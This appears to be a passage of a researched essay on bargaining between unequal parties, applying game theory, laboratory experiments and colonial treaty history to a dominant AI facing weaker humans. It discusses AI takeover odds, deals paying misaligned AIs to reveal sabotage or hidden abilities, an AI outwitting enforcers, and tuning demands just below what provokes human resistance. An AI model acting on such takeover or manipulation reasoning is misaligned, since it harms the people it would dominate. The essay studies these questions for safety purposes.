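Kokotajlo is unsure whether commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks AI could make them worse, because a system might commit itself by changing its own code. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, claimed that superintelligent systems could solve the problem by not modelling each other until they had committed. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap in demands from ending in disaster.

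Greater intelligence need not prevent these conflicts either. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) distinguishes the strategy that is best given what an agent knows when it chooses from the one that turns out best in hindsight. A commitment that risks war can be the best choice beforehand, even though war is always wasteful in hindsight.

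### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that cannot agree on what is fair might still agree to make conflict less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as they would have been in the original game, however it would have gone.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. If both representatives send armies to claim it, both countries get −3. If one claims the desert and the other only defends its existing territory, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

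The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. The representatives now face a game with the same structure as the original, so they should play it the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, they make clashing claims without armies, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. A country that would have won the desert still wins it. Each country follows the new instructions only if the other does too.

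These arrangements are attractive partly because no one has to give up bargaining power. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, emphasises this advantage and gives simulated war as an example. If talks fail, the parties simulate the war they would have fought and honour the result.

The same feature is a serious limitation for a weak party. In the running case, a simulated war would still give the strong party the 20 units 95 percent of the time. The strong party would expect 99 units instead of 97, and the weak party would expect 1 instead of 0. Each saves exactly what it would have spent on fighting, but the weak party still loses nearly everything.

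Simulated war could even leave the weak party worse off. If the weak party has only 2 units left, the strong party has no reason to launch a real attack, which would use up 2 units to gain an expected 1.9. A simulated attack uses up nothing, so the strong party would have a reason to demand one. For this kind of problem, DiGiovanni suggests a condition called participation independence, under which an agent demands no more than it would have if its counterpart had refused to take part. A weak party would need a guarantee like this before agreeing to simulated war.

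Newer methods can give the losing side some of the gains. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, when one driver dares and the other swerves, the daring driver gets 5 and the swerving driver gets 1. By committing in advance to different actions and a payment, the drivers can raise the swerving driver's payoff to 3 while leaving the daring driver's at 5. They also replace the crash, in which each driver would have lost 9, with an outcome in which each loses only 2. This helps the weaker side but doesn't change how the drivers settle who wins.

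### Cooperation between agents that never meet

An AI that has learned it is strong might still have a reason to act as though it had not. A very large universe may contain many other agents that reason as it does, some weak and some strong. They cannot communicate, but the AI's own choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. If it spares a weaker party here, it can expect similar agents elsewhere to spare weaker parties that share its goals. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

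*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats such cooperation as a bargaining problem. When there are very many agents, what one agent does for itself adds almost nothing to the total it cares about. Its gains depend mostly on what others do for its goals, so it has to estimate how common each kind of agent is.

In the running case, the AI might add up all the units held by agents with its goals, wherever they are. Universal restraint would leave those agents with 18.5 fewer units whenever they are strong and 18.5 more whenever they are weak. The AI would therefore gain only if those agents are weak in more than half of these encounters. It might doubt that they are, especially if its goals arise mainly in systems that go on to dominate their surroundings.

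Treutlein also examines how quickly the gains shrink when an agent thinks other types are rare. In a model with square-root returns to resources, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability the agent assigns to the other type, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. With logarithmic returns, they fall more slowly. His model assumes that all agents share the same prior probabilities, and he considers relaxing this assumption important future work.

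Distant cooperation also doesn't settle what the default, or disagreement point, should be. The agents might measure gains against the outcome where each acts for itself, or against the hostile fallback in Nash's game with threats. Treutlein thinks coercion should be irrelevant because these agents make no explicit threats, but he allows that threats might matter for the same reason that bargaining does. He leaves the choice between the two defaults open.

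*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* rejects the suggestion that a misaligned AI would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. It argues that people misunderstand the decision theories behind this suggestion when they expect agents who follow them to be friendly to one another.

### Keeping the commitment once power is known

Other parties can rely on a commitment only if they can check it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose breach other players can detect by observing the game. One kind is disarmament, in which a player promises not to use certain actions. This works if the other players can respond to a breach. If a dominant agent breaks its promise by seizing everything the weak party has, the weak party discovers the breach too late to respond.

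The weak party would therefore need to understand beforehand how the strong party makes decisions. If it cannot distinguish a sincere promise from a good imitation, it will treat sincere and insincere agents alike, so an agent gains nothing by being sincere. Highly capable AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, but it is much less clear that humans could inspect a superintelligent system reliably enough.

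A sincere agent may also have a reason to change its mind once it learns that it is strong, because it could then get more by using or threatening force. An updateless agent would still keep its commitment, but this leaves open why a powerful AI would be updateless.

One suggestion is that selection will favour updateless reasoning because agents that make useful commitments will do better. Replying to a reader of his 2023 post, DiGiovanni agrees that a commitment can benefit an agent when it changes how others behave. But he thinks selection would work against agents that honour commitments they never made when doing so leaves them worse off and influences nobody. An AI that gained something by publicly binding itself while weak is therefore in a different position from one that is already strong when it realises it would once have agreed to be bound.

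Outside enforcement may not help, because, as Mohseni warned, a powerful AI might outwit the enforcer.

Risk aversion cannot replace a commitment either. It makes boundaries attractive before an agent knows its power, but has almost no effect once the strong party knows its odds. With square-root utility, the strong party values an attack worth 97 on average the same as a guaranteed 96.95, because it loses only a few units if the attack fails.

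The effect is much larger when a failed attack would leave an AI with nothing and its chances of success are only moderate. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI with an even chance of taking over. If its utility is the square root of its resources, it would accept a quarter of the universe in exchange for not attacking, whereas a risk-neutral AI would want half. With a 95 percent chance of success, the risk-averse AI would want about 90 percent.

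### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Under several recent proposals, humans would make agreements with AI systems before those systems become dominant. Humans are the stronger party in these deals, so the AI has to judge whether they will keep their promises after it has helped them.

Redwood Research would offer to pay an early AI for revealing that it is misaligned, ending any sabotage, or helping to make later systems safe. Because the AI cannot enforce a contract in court, the money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of it would stay in escrow until society was stable and humans had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a similar deal in which AIs promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans later pay the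 AIs that complied, if they can also verify that those AIs will spend the money acceptably.

An early AI may accept a modest offer because its alternatives are poor. Suppose an AI values each additional unit of resources equally, has a 1 percent chance of taking control of all resources, and thinks humans are 50 percent likely to keep their promises. It would accept a promise of slightly more than 2 percent of all resources. The same AI with a 95 percent chance of taking control would refuse even a promise of everything, since it would expect to receive only half on average. Redwood Research likewise expects powerful AIs that always want more resources to ignore such offers and try to take over.

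AI systems have plenty of reasons to doubt what humans tell them, since developers control nearly everything a model sees and routinely place it in fictional situations to test its behaviour. Lukas Finnveden therefore proposed in *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that companies adopt a policy explaining when they will tell their models the truth. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) offers a tentative version. A company would reserve special tags for statements in which it promises, with narrow exceptions, not to deceive its models. It would block outsiders from using the tags, record every use and publish quarterly reports on its compliance.

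The draft also asks companies to keep the weights of deployed models, so that the companies can later compensate those models for harms suffered while helping humans. But it makes no firm commitment to compensate them, because Forethought has not worked out the details. A model would also have to believe that the policy was real, so Forethought suggests adopting one early, so that public discussion of it creates a record that would be hard to fake.

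Humans and early AIs might fail to reach a deal even if they trusted each other completely. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives less than 80 percent confidence that they will have a large, clearly recognisable range of possible agreements. A company cannot promise an AI part of the distant future on behalf of all humanity. If capabilities grow very quickly, there may also be little time between when humans can still control an AI without a deal and when nothing they can credibly offer will satisfy it.

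The taxonomy therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. For example, an AI could immediately show that it had been hiding its abilities, and be paid at once. A promise not to take over is harder to trade, because humans could probably verify it only in retrospect.

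## Laboratory experiments with people of unequal power

In most of the models so far, the strong party takes everything its power can secure, but people do this less consistently. Economists have paid volunteers to bargain, threaten, fight and take from each other after giving one of them more power, usually at random to isolate its effect. The strong sometimes settle for less than they could expect from fighting, but they often reject terms that ignore their strength. The weak sometimes resist even when they lose a lot by doing so.

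### Whether a better fallback shifts the whole division

Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991), in *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, studied a rule called deal-me-out, under which an outside option only sets the minimum a party receives. The parties split the total equally unless one could get more than half by leaving, in which case that party gets exactly what leaving would give it. The usual alternative treats the outside options as the disagreement point, so each party first gets the value of its own option and they split only what remains.

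Suppose two people are dividing 100, and one could get 60 elsewhere while the other could get 30. Deal-me-out gives them 60 and 40. Splitting the remainder gives them 65 and 35.

Like the 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues, a recent experiment on threats happens to favour the floor. For *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) recruited 742 people in the United States through an online labour market and paid them $7.01 each on average. In each of 11 rounds, two strangers had one minute to divide 100 tokens by sending each other proposals. They could agree on any division except an exactly equal one. If they failed to agree, each received a fallback that both had known from the start.

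When the fallbacks were 60 and 30, the person with 30 got almost all of the 10 tokens that an agreement added, so the division was close to 60 and 40. When the fallbacks were 40 and 30, the person with 40 got more than half the total, but less than the 55 that splitting the added tokens equally would give. These results fit better with a fallback that acts as a floor than with one that shifts the whole division. But Heinicke and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people settle near an even split because they dislike inequality. That explanation is less reassuring for a weak party, because a dominant AI would have outside options but might not dislike inequality.

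### A threat that would hurt both sides

In the main part of the experiment, one person in each pair, the holder, had a "nuclear option". If the talks failed, the holder could reduce the other person's payoff to 0, but the holder's own payoff would then fall to 9. The holder's fallback was never below 30, so a holder who used the option always lost at least 21 tokens. The option therefore resembles burning in the running case, not seizure.

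In one version, the holder could use the option after any failed negotiation. In the other, the holder had to activate it first and could do so during the talks as a visible warning. The other person did not learn whether the holder had used the option until the end of the whole experiment, so holders could not build a reputation by using it.

Holders did not gain overall. When the option was always available, they earned 0.6 tokens less per round than people who bargained without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their partners earned 2.5 tokens less. Holders who reached an agreement got better terms, but more of the agreements were wasteful than without the option, and holders occasionally used it.

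Some agreements were wasteful because the fallbacks already added up to more than 100 tokens. With fallbacks of 60 and 50, for example, the two people would get 110 tokens in total if they let the minute run out, but only 100 if they made a deal. The table shows, in percentage points, how the option changed the share of negotiations that ended in agreement.

| Effect of a deal on the joint total | Option always available | Holder has to activate the option |
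|---|---|---|
| Raises it | −1 | −2 |
| Leaves it unchanged | +14 | +20 |
| Lowers it | +10 | +24 |

The changes in the top row are small enough to be chance, and the evidence for the 10-point increase is fairly weak, but the evidence for the other changes is much stronger. The option pushed the other side into deals that were not worth making and did not help people reach worthwhile ones. Heinicke and colleagues also measured efficiency on a scale where 100 percent means a pair always ended up with the larger possible total. Efficiency fell from 84 percent without the option to 57 percent when the option was always available, and to 53 percent when the holder had to activate it.

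A holder who cared only about tokens would never use the option, and a partner who knew this would ignore it. Of the actual holders, 85 percent never used it. But partners could not be sure that a holder wouldn't, and people generally expected holders to use it more often than they did. When asked why a holder might use it, 44 percent chose anger. A little doubt about the holder's temper therefore gave the threat some of the credibility that commitment provides in Nash's game with threats.

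The option raised holders' shares by less than Nash's game predicts. In some pairs, the holder's fallback was 30 and the partner's was 60, so the partner had much more to lose. In Nash's game, a holder in such a pair who could bind itself to use the option would raise its share from 35 to 54.5 tokens, a gain of 19.5. In the experiment, holders gained 6.7 tokens when they had to activate the option and 1.8 when it was always available. Activation helped mainly against stubborn partners, who raised their offers by about 8 tokens after seeing the warning.

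### Unequal strength and the choice to fight

In the running case, the strong party can also gain by fighting. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, studied how this affects the chance of a peaceful settlement. The 288 students in their main experiment, all from Munich, played 30 rounds with changing partners and earned €26 on average, plus a €4 fee for turning up. In each round, two players bargained over a prize of 549 points, worth about €11.

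If the players did not agree, they fought. Each player spent points on units of effort, and their chance of winning the prize was their share of the total effort. Neither player got back the points they spent, whoever won. In some sessions the players were almost equally strong, with a unit of effort costing one player 4 points and the other 5. In others the costs were 2 and 7, which should let the stronger player win about 78 percent of the time.

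In one form of bargaining, the experimenters proposed a division that reflected the players' strength, and each player could accept or reject it. In the other, both players named the amount they wanted and fought if their demands added up to more than the prize.

| How the players bargained | Fights when almost equal | Fights when very unequal |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory proposed a division | 33.6% | 35.9% |
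| The players named their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |

Unequal strength had little effect on fighting when the players only had to answer a proposal, but it doubled the number of fights when they named their own demands. An even split was an obvious choice for almost equal players, and 67 percent of them asked for half. Only 13 percent of very unequal players did so, and no other number was equally obvious to them.

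Herbst and colleagues then suggested a division to very unequal players but left them free to make any demand. The players still fought 51.2 percent of the time. Critch recommends boundaries as defaults partly because everyone can see where they are. This result suggests that it may not be enough for both sides to see the same default, although a number on a screen is easier to disregard than a wall.

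### Who rejects the terms

In these sessions, most rejections of the laboratory's proposal came from the weak player. When strength was very unequal, the proposal gave the strong player 427 points and the weak player 122. Strong players rejected it 8.6 percent of the time and weak players 32.9 percent, even though a weak player could expect only about 27 points from a fight.

Herbst and colleagues think the weak players cared about how they did relative to the other player. Accepting guaranteed that they would finish behind, while fighting gave them a small chance of finishing ahead. Biologists have described a similar "desperado effect" in animals. A permanently weak animal that always gives in always loses, so a fight against bad odds may be its best chance.

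When the terms ignored their strength, strong players became the ones more likely to reject them. In another set of sessions, very unequal players received the offer designed for almost equal ones, which gave 305 points to the strong player and 244 to the weak one. Weak players now rejected it only 8.1 percent of the time, while strong players rejected it 45.4 percent of the time. Strong players could expect about 332 points from a fight, 27 more than the offer gave them.

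Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, found the same thing with a simpler rule. In their experiment, 180 students at a private American university played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 francs, worth $4. In half the sessions, two players could avoid a fight by agreeing to toss a coin for the prize. The toss was binding and took no account of strength. In the unequal sessions, a franc spent on fighting bought the strong player four times as many lottery tickets as it bought the weak one. In the more balanced sessions, it bought one and a half times as many.

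A self-interested strong player should always fight in the unequal sessions, because a fight is worth 64 francs to it and the coin only 50. In the balanced sessions, a fight is worth 36, so it should always accept the coin. The students followed this pattern only loosely:

| | Unequal | More balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player chose to fight | 60% | 33% |
| Weak player chose to fight | 6% | 13% |
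| Rounds that ended in a fight | 63% | 40% |

A boundary-based default is more like the coin than the adjusted proposals, because its terms do not improve as a party grows stronger. The experiments suggest that many people, though far from all, would fight if they were in the strong party's position and were offered 85 when an attack was worth 97. Strong players in Kimbrough and colleagues' unequal sessions agreed to the coin about 40 percent of the time, and it still raised the players' combined earnings from 54.8 to 76.1 francs per round.

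Peaceful agreements also gave the weak more than Nash's split of the saving would. When very unequal players in Munich made compatible demands, the strong ones got 312 points on average, slightly less than the 318 they got from fighting. The weak ones got 178, compared with about 3 from fighting. This looks like the floor in the outside-option model, because the weak party kept most of what peace saved. However, the averages leave out every pair whose demands were incompatible, so they understate how much the strong players demanded.

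Restraint also faded with practice. In the unequal sessions, Kimbrough and colleagues found that strong players chose to fight more often as the rounds went on, and weak players less often. In Munich, the share of weak players who rejected a very unequal proposal fell to about 20 percent in later rounds. *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?* describes a similar change in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The players started with large and very unequal sums of money. At first they showed concern for fairness, but over time the rich became more selfish and the poor learned to tolerate it.

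### Spending on arms

In these contests the experimenters decided who was strong, but in others the players chose how much of their wealth to spend on fighting. This let researchers test Hirshleifer's paradox of power, the tendency of poorer sides to fight harder and so catch up. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) found support for the paradox in 24 experiments with 279 people. But a dominant agent would probably be too far ahead for the paradox to help the weak.

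In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) let people divide their resources between production and protection before they bargained. If the talks failed, the winner of the conflict took everything. Most participants were wary of the other side's intentions and wasted resources by spending too much on preparing for failure. But many then compromised even when a conflict would have paid them more, and this reluctance to fight saved some resources.

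### Destroying what is about to be taken

The experiments described so far gave the weak player a chance to bargain or to win. In the power-to-take game, the weaker player can do neither. Bosman and van Winden (2000), in *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game*, describe the rules:

1. Two people each earn money by completing a task.
2. One of them, the taker, announces what share of the other's earnings it will take.
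3. The other, the responder, can destroy any part of its own earnings before the transfer.
4. The taker receives the announced share of whatever remains.

Responders cannot affect the taker's own earnings, and they lose money by destroying their own unless the taker has claimed everything. A purely self-interested responder would therefore destroy nothing, and a taker who expected this would claim nearly all of the responder's earnings.

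In the original experiments, takers claimed a little under 60 percent on average. In *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-Take Experiment*, Bosman and van Winden (2002) asked responders about their feelings and found that larger claims made them angrier, and that negative emotions drove them to destroy income. When those emotions were intense, responders destroyed all of it. Responders' expectations about the claim also affected whether they punished the taker.

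Takers in this game have a reason to moderate their claims. Suppose the responder has 20 units. If the taker claims 60 percent, a responder who destroys everything gives up 8 units to deprive the taker of 12. If the taker claims 90 percent, the responder gives up only 2 units to deprive the taker of 18. Larger claims make people angrier and also reduce what they lose by retaliating.

The experiments suggest that anger could make the weak party in the running case carry out its threat to destroy its own 20 units, even without a binding commitment. Unlike Hume's imagined creatures, responders can make the taker feel their resentment, as long as they can destroy something the taker wants.

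But in the running case, the strong party would prefer joint work to an attack only if it expected the weak party to destroy its holdings in more than about 63 percent of attacks. Without joint work, the threshold rises to about 89 percent.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that the power to destroy can also benefit both sides. They let defeated players in a contest destroy resources instead of leaving them for the winner. When players met only once, this could reduce the effort players put into taking and leave more for everyone. When players met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after heavy early fighting. But players had to send a costly signal of their intentions before they could reach peace.

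### From students to a dominant AI

The experimenters made one player stronger and held almost everything else constant. This let them show that power changed people's choices, which is hard to establish from wars or wage disputes. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to a dominant AI.

The strong players in these contests were far from dominant. Even the strongest were predicted to win only about 80 percent of their fights, compared with 95 percent in the running case, and they had to pay for each fight. The players were also equals outside the laboratory, and their roles changed within it. In Munich the computer randomly reassigned the strong and weak roles every round, and Kimbrough and colleagues' students swapped roles halfway through. A strong player who spared a weak one had therefore often been weak, or soon would be. An AI that expected to stay dominant would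 not be restrained by such experience.

The rewards for using power were tiny. In the unequal coin-toss sessions, a strong player expected to gain 14 francs (56 cents) by fighting, and only four of the 30 rounds counted towards their pay. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that these weak incentives may explain why strong players did not fight more. Larger sums do seem to affect behaviour. When researchers in India had people bargain over sums of up to slightly more than participants' average yearly income, those making offers gave away a smaller share of the larger amounts.

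The experimenters also enforced every settlement. A player who lost the coin toss could not ignore the result and attack, and once a player had accepted 122 points, no one could demand half of them a minute later. Bargaining models of war suggest that the hardest part of peace between unequal parties is getting them to keep such agreements, which these experiments did not test.

An AI's motives may also differ from those of human players. A strong player may accept an even chance at the prize out of fairness, dislike of conflict or miscalculation. An AI that cared only about its own share and calculated accurately would have none of these reasons, so in the unequal coin-toss sessions it would fight every time instead of 60 percent of the time. The restraint in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about how an AI would behave, unless training had given it similar motives.

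The evidence on resistance is more useful here, because the weak party would still be human. People rejected low offers, and some destroyed their own earnings out of anger, so an AI that expected people always to accept the best available terms would sometimes be wrong. But they gave up only a few euros or dollars, and they were angry with a fellow human participant. They might behave differently if they faced a machine and could lose their homes or lives. An AI that understood human anger well could also keep each demand just below the level that provokes it, or take only what people cannot destroy.

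## The historical record of agreements between unequal parties

Outside the laboratory, the stronger side could often take the weaker side's land or independence, and no authority could make it keep its word. Strong parties still bargained quite often. They may have expected to lose too much by fighting, depended on the weaker side, cared about their reputation, feared rivals, or chosen to bind themselves. Usually more than one of these reasons applied, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

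### Buying land instead of seizing it

Colonists and later the United States acquired nearly all the land of North America's Native nations, much of it through treaties. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) examines why colonists and the United States bought land in some periods and fought for it in others. Its answer resembles the bargaining model of war, in that the price of land depends on what each side expects to happen in a fight.

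They compared the number of treaties with the number of battles. According to John Tierney's summary of their work, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the army expanded during the Civil War, battles became much more common and treaties stopped. A summary from the International Center for Law & Economics puts the turning point earlier, at about 1830.

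The proposed explanation is that the United States created a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they had good reason to buy it instead. The army shifted much of the cost of fighting to taxpayers elsewhere, and its officers could win promotion in battle.

We can see the effect by changing the running case so that the strong party's losses from an attack are 25 units. Even after counting its expected gains, the party as a whole would expect to end up 6 units worse off. But if the settlers who get the land bear only 5 of the 25 units, they expect to end up 14 units better off, and they will lobby for war.

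The counts are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. Congress ended formal treaty-making in 1871, and the government then acquired land through statutes and executive orders, so treaties would have stopped whether or not bargaining did. Early battles may also be missing from the counts. Wooster reports in *Military-Indian Conflict* that the army had taken part in more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes by 1900, and that civilian volunteers and state units fought an unknown number more. If settlers did most of the fighting before 1840, the missing battles probably come disproportionately from the years that look peaceful. Anderson and McChesney also recognised that many western nations were nomadic and had no leaders who could commit everyone to a treaty, which made deals harder to reach.

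### Why force was expensive

Kades (2000) argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that colonists and the United States chose the combination of methods that got them land most cheaply. War was seldom the cheapest method. In the 1670s, King Philip's War destroyed or damaged more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its adult men. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that a war could win nothing but land, which cost less to buy. Henry Knox, his Secretary of War, made the same comparison in 1790.

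But Kades thinks "raid or trade" is a false choice, because American negotiators also used bluffs, fraud, bribes and threats. The Supreme Court also helped them in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) by holding that only the United States could acquire land from Native nations, which stopped private buyers from bidding up the price.

Kades illustrates the negotiations with a game in which a peaceful transfer of land creates a gain of 10 units. Each side can bargain hard or be conciliatory, and they fight only if both bargain hard. The payoffs are as follows, with the United States first:

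| | Tribe bargains hard | Tribe is conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| United States bargains hard | 2, 0 | 9, 1 |
| United States is conciliatory | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

If the tribe is sure to bargain hard, the United States does better by accepting 3 than by fighting for 2. Its threat of war is therefore not entirely credible, even though it would win. Two outcomes are stable. In one, the United States gets 9 and the tribe gets 1, and in the other, the United States gets 3 and the tribe gets 7. Kades uses this to explain why the stronger side still used bluffs and displays of force, which moved the outcome towards 9 and 1.

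The tribe loses its leverage if war becomes slightly less damaging to the United States. If fighting left the United States with 4 units instead of 2, it would do best to bargain hard whatever the tribe did, and the tribe could only choose between getting 1 unit and getting 0.

In some places, it mattered whether the stronger party depended on the weaker one. The French had more peaceful relations with Native nations than the British did, and Kades suggests this may be because the French mainly traded furs and relied on skilled Native trappers. The British mostly wanted to farm, and their fields replaced the forests where Native people hunted, so the land was often worth more to them without its inhabitants.

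Settlement also made it harder for Native nations to refuse to sell land. By one estimate Kades cites, smallpox and other European diseases reduced the Native population of New England from 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 by 1675. Settlers' crops and livestock drove away the game the tribes relied on, so nearby land lost much of its value to them.

Settlers could do much of this harm without entering a tribe's remaining land, so a boundary-based default that prohibited only invasion would have allowed it. To protect a weak party, the default would also have to cover harm caused from outside the boundary, such as disease or the loss of migrating animals.

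### Harsher terms as power shifted

If the expense and risk of using force restrained the United States, treaties should have become worse for Native nations as it grew stronger. Spirling tested this in his 2012 article, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, which he describes in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014). He collected around 600 documents dating from 1784 to 1911. American Indian magazine's *1871* puts the number of treaties the United States had ratified by 1868 at about 368. Spirling's total is much higher because he included unratified treaties and later agreements.

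Spirling used software to measure how similar the documents' wording was. He then placed each document on a scale of harshness using principal components analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of items differs. He interpreted the scale with the help of well-known treaties.

Spirling found little evidence that terms changed in 1871, when the president lost the power to make treaties with Native American tribes and the House of Representatives gained more say over agreements. Terms had already worsened in the 1820s, as the United States became more powerful and the tribes weaker. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, particular institutions make little difference to what the weaker side gets.

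The timing fits an explanation based on relative power, but it doesn't show how much was due to force becoming easier to use and how much to the loss of rival powers. Until the War of 1812, Native nations could ally with Britain against the United States, and they lost most of that leverage afterwards. The population balance was also shifting in the settlers' favour. A history of treaty-making from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln describes the years after 1812 as a buyer's market, in which poverty and pressure from settlers left Native nations with little choice but to sell.

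Spirling's scale measures the terms of treaties, which the United States did not always honor. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Three years later, a group of Cherokee who had no authority from their nation signed a treaty giving up its land in the East, and the army then forced most of the Cherokee who remained there to move west.

In California, more than 100 Native nations agreed in 1851 to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The U.S. Senate refused to ratify their 18 treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of the state's senators explained that the reserved land contained minerals and that the whole army could not keep miners off it. The government doubted that it could restrain its own citizens, even if it had wanted to respect the boundaries.

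Those same miners respected one another's boundaries. Kades describes John Umbeck's research on the California gold rush, in which thousands of armed men worked in remote areas with no official authority. They rarely fought, and their rules gave each of them a claim of roughly equal value. Umbeck had expected this because guns made the miners about equally dangerous.

### Why weak states refuse demands

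Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, points out that states usually direct threats at much weaker opponents and that these threats often fail, although the treaties might suggest that a strong party can simply name its terms. He attributes the failures to the weak side's concern for its reputation. A state that gives in may look like an easy target for later demands, so it wants compensation for that risk. The strong side can compensate it by asking for less or making a side payment, but Sechser argues that military strength makes the strong side more likely to underestimate how much compensation is needed.

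The weak party in the earlier example could hold off an attack four times in ten. To avoid a war, it would give up as many as 13 of its 20 units if it expected no further disputes. If it expected to lose another 2 units later because it gave in, it would give up only 11. A strong party that overlooks this demands 13 and has to fight. It can then expect 10 units, one less than the 11 it could have had peacefully.

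Sechser's main example, which Fearon also used, is Finland's rejection of Soviet demands in 1939. The Finns fought much better than expected and kept their independence, but they lost more land in the peace treaty than Stalin had originally demanded. In an essay published by UVA Batten, *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, Sechser compared this to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which also followed failed threats and soon went badly for the invader.

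Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, calls the link between unequal power and conflict in Sechser's model "tenuous". The model assumes that the weak state considers future disputes more likely than the strong state does, and that this disagreement grows as the power gap widens. If both states shared the same expectations, as in the usual bargaining model, the strong party in the example would know about the 2 units and demand only 11. Debs sees no clear reason why the weak state should expect more disputes. In standard models of reputation, the stronger side usually has more to protect because it deals with many opponents.

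In Debs's model, a state makes an offer in each of two periods and cannot promise in the first what it will offer in the second. He finds that this does not by itself cause war, because the other side can ask for more at the start. But a very strong state expects that a war would probably be decisive and that it would win. After a decisive win, it would not need to make concessions in the second period, so it may prefer to crush its opponent.

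Both sides can still be optimistic. The strong side hopes its enemy will collapse in the first battle, while the weak side hopes to survive that battle and hold out until its enemy tires of fighting. Debs applies this to the war between Japan and the United States from 1941 to 1945. His account is less encouraging for a weak party than Sechser's, because a dominant agent's enemies are unlikely to survive the first battle and the agent loses too little in a conflict to tire of it.

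Strong states may also make demands that they expect the other side to refuse. According to the introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War*, coercion can fail because accepting the demands would threaten the weak state's survival. The book examines thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War, and suggests that the United States sometimes made such demands to reduce the political and diplomatic damage of going to war. If so, some of these threats achieved what the strong side wanted even though the weak state refused.

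A weak state also has to believe that giving in will bring it peace. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion requires a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat. Debs gives the example of Muammar Gaddafi, who agreed to abandon Libya's nuclear weapons programme after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. In 2011, rebels with NATO's support overthrew and killed him, even though the United States had a reputation to lose among states with nuclear programmes. When an American official proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had reason to be sceptical.

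### The norm against conquest

Since 1945, the rule against taking territory by force has been the closest thing to a boundary-based default between states. The United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Mark Zacher's 2001 study of the territorial integrity norm found about forty attempts to take territory since the Second World War, relatively few of which succeeded. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* claims that the violent death of whole states virtually ceased after 1945.

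Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used more comprehensive data and found less restraint. States largely stopped trying to conquer entire countries, but they kept trying to take parts of them, much more often than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war. A state that loses a small area has less reason to fight over it, as in Fearon's model of repeated demands.

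Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the land's material or ethnic value mostly fails to explain these seizures. They suggest that military officers often want to be seen taking territory because it helps their careers. As with the settlers who lobbied for war, people within the strong party can gain from an attack that does little for the party as a whole.

The decline in large conquests does not by itself prove that the norm caused it. Nuclear weapons spread during the same period, and the United States formed alliances with many states that might otherwise have been easy targets. The norm probably works in part by making conquest less profitable, since other states may impose sanctions or refuse to recognise the new border.

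In the running case, where force is an outside option, such measures would have to remove at least about 63 percent of the value of the 20 seized units before the strong party preferred peaceful cooperation. Other parties would also have to be strong enough to impose these measures. An agent stronger than all the others combined may be able to ignore the measures.

Strong states also supported the norm when it required little sacrifice, since a rule that protects existing borders is most attractive to states that already hold what they want. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) points out that the United States had completed its conquests by the time Woodrow Wilson defended territorial integrity. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) challenges the idea that the norm began after 1945 by examining how nineteenth-century empires also refrained from conquest.

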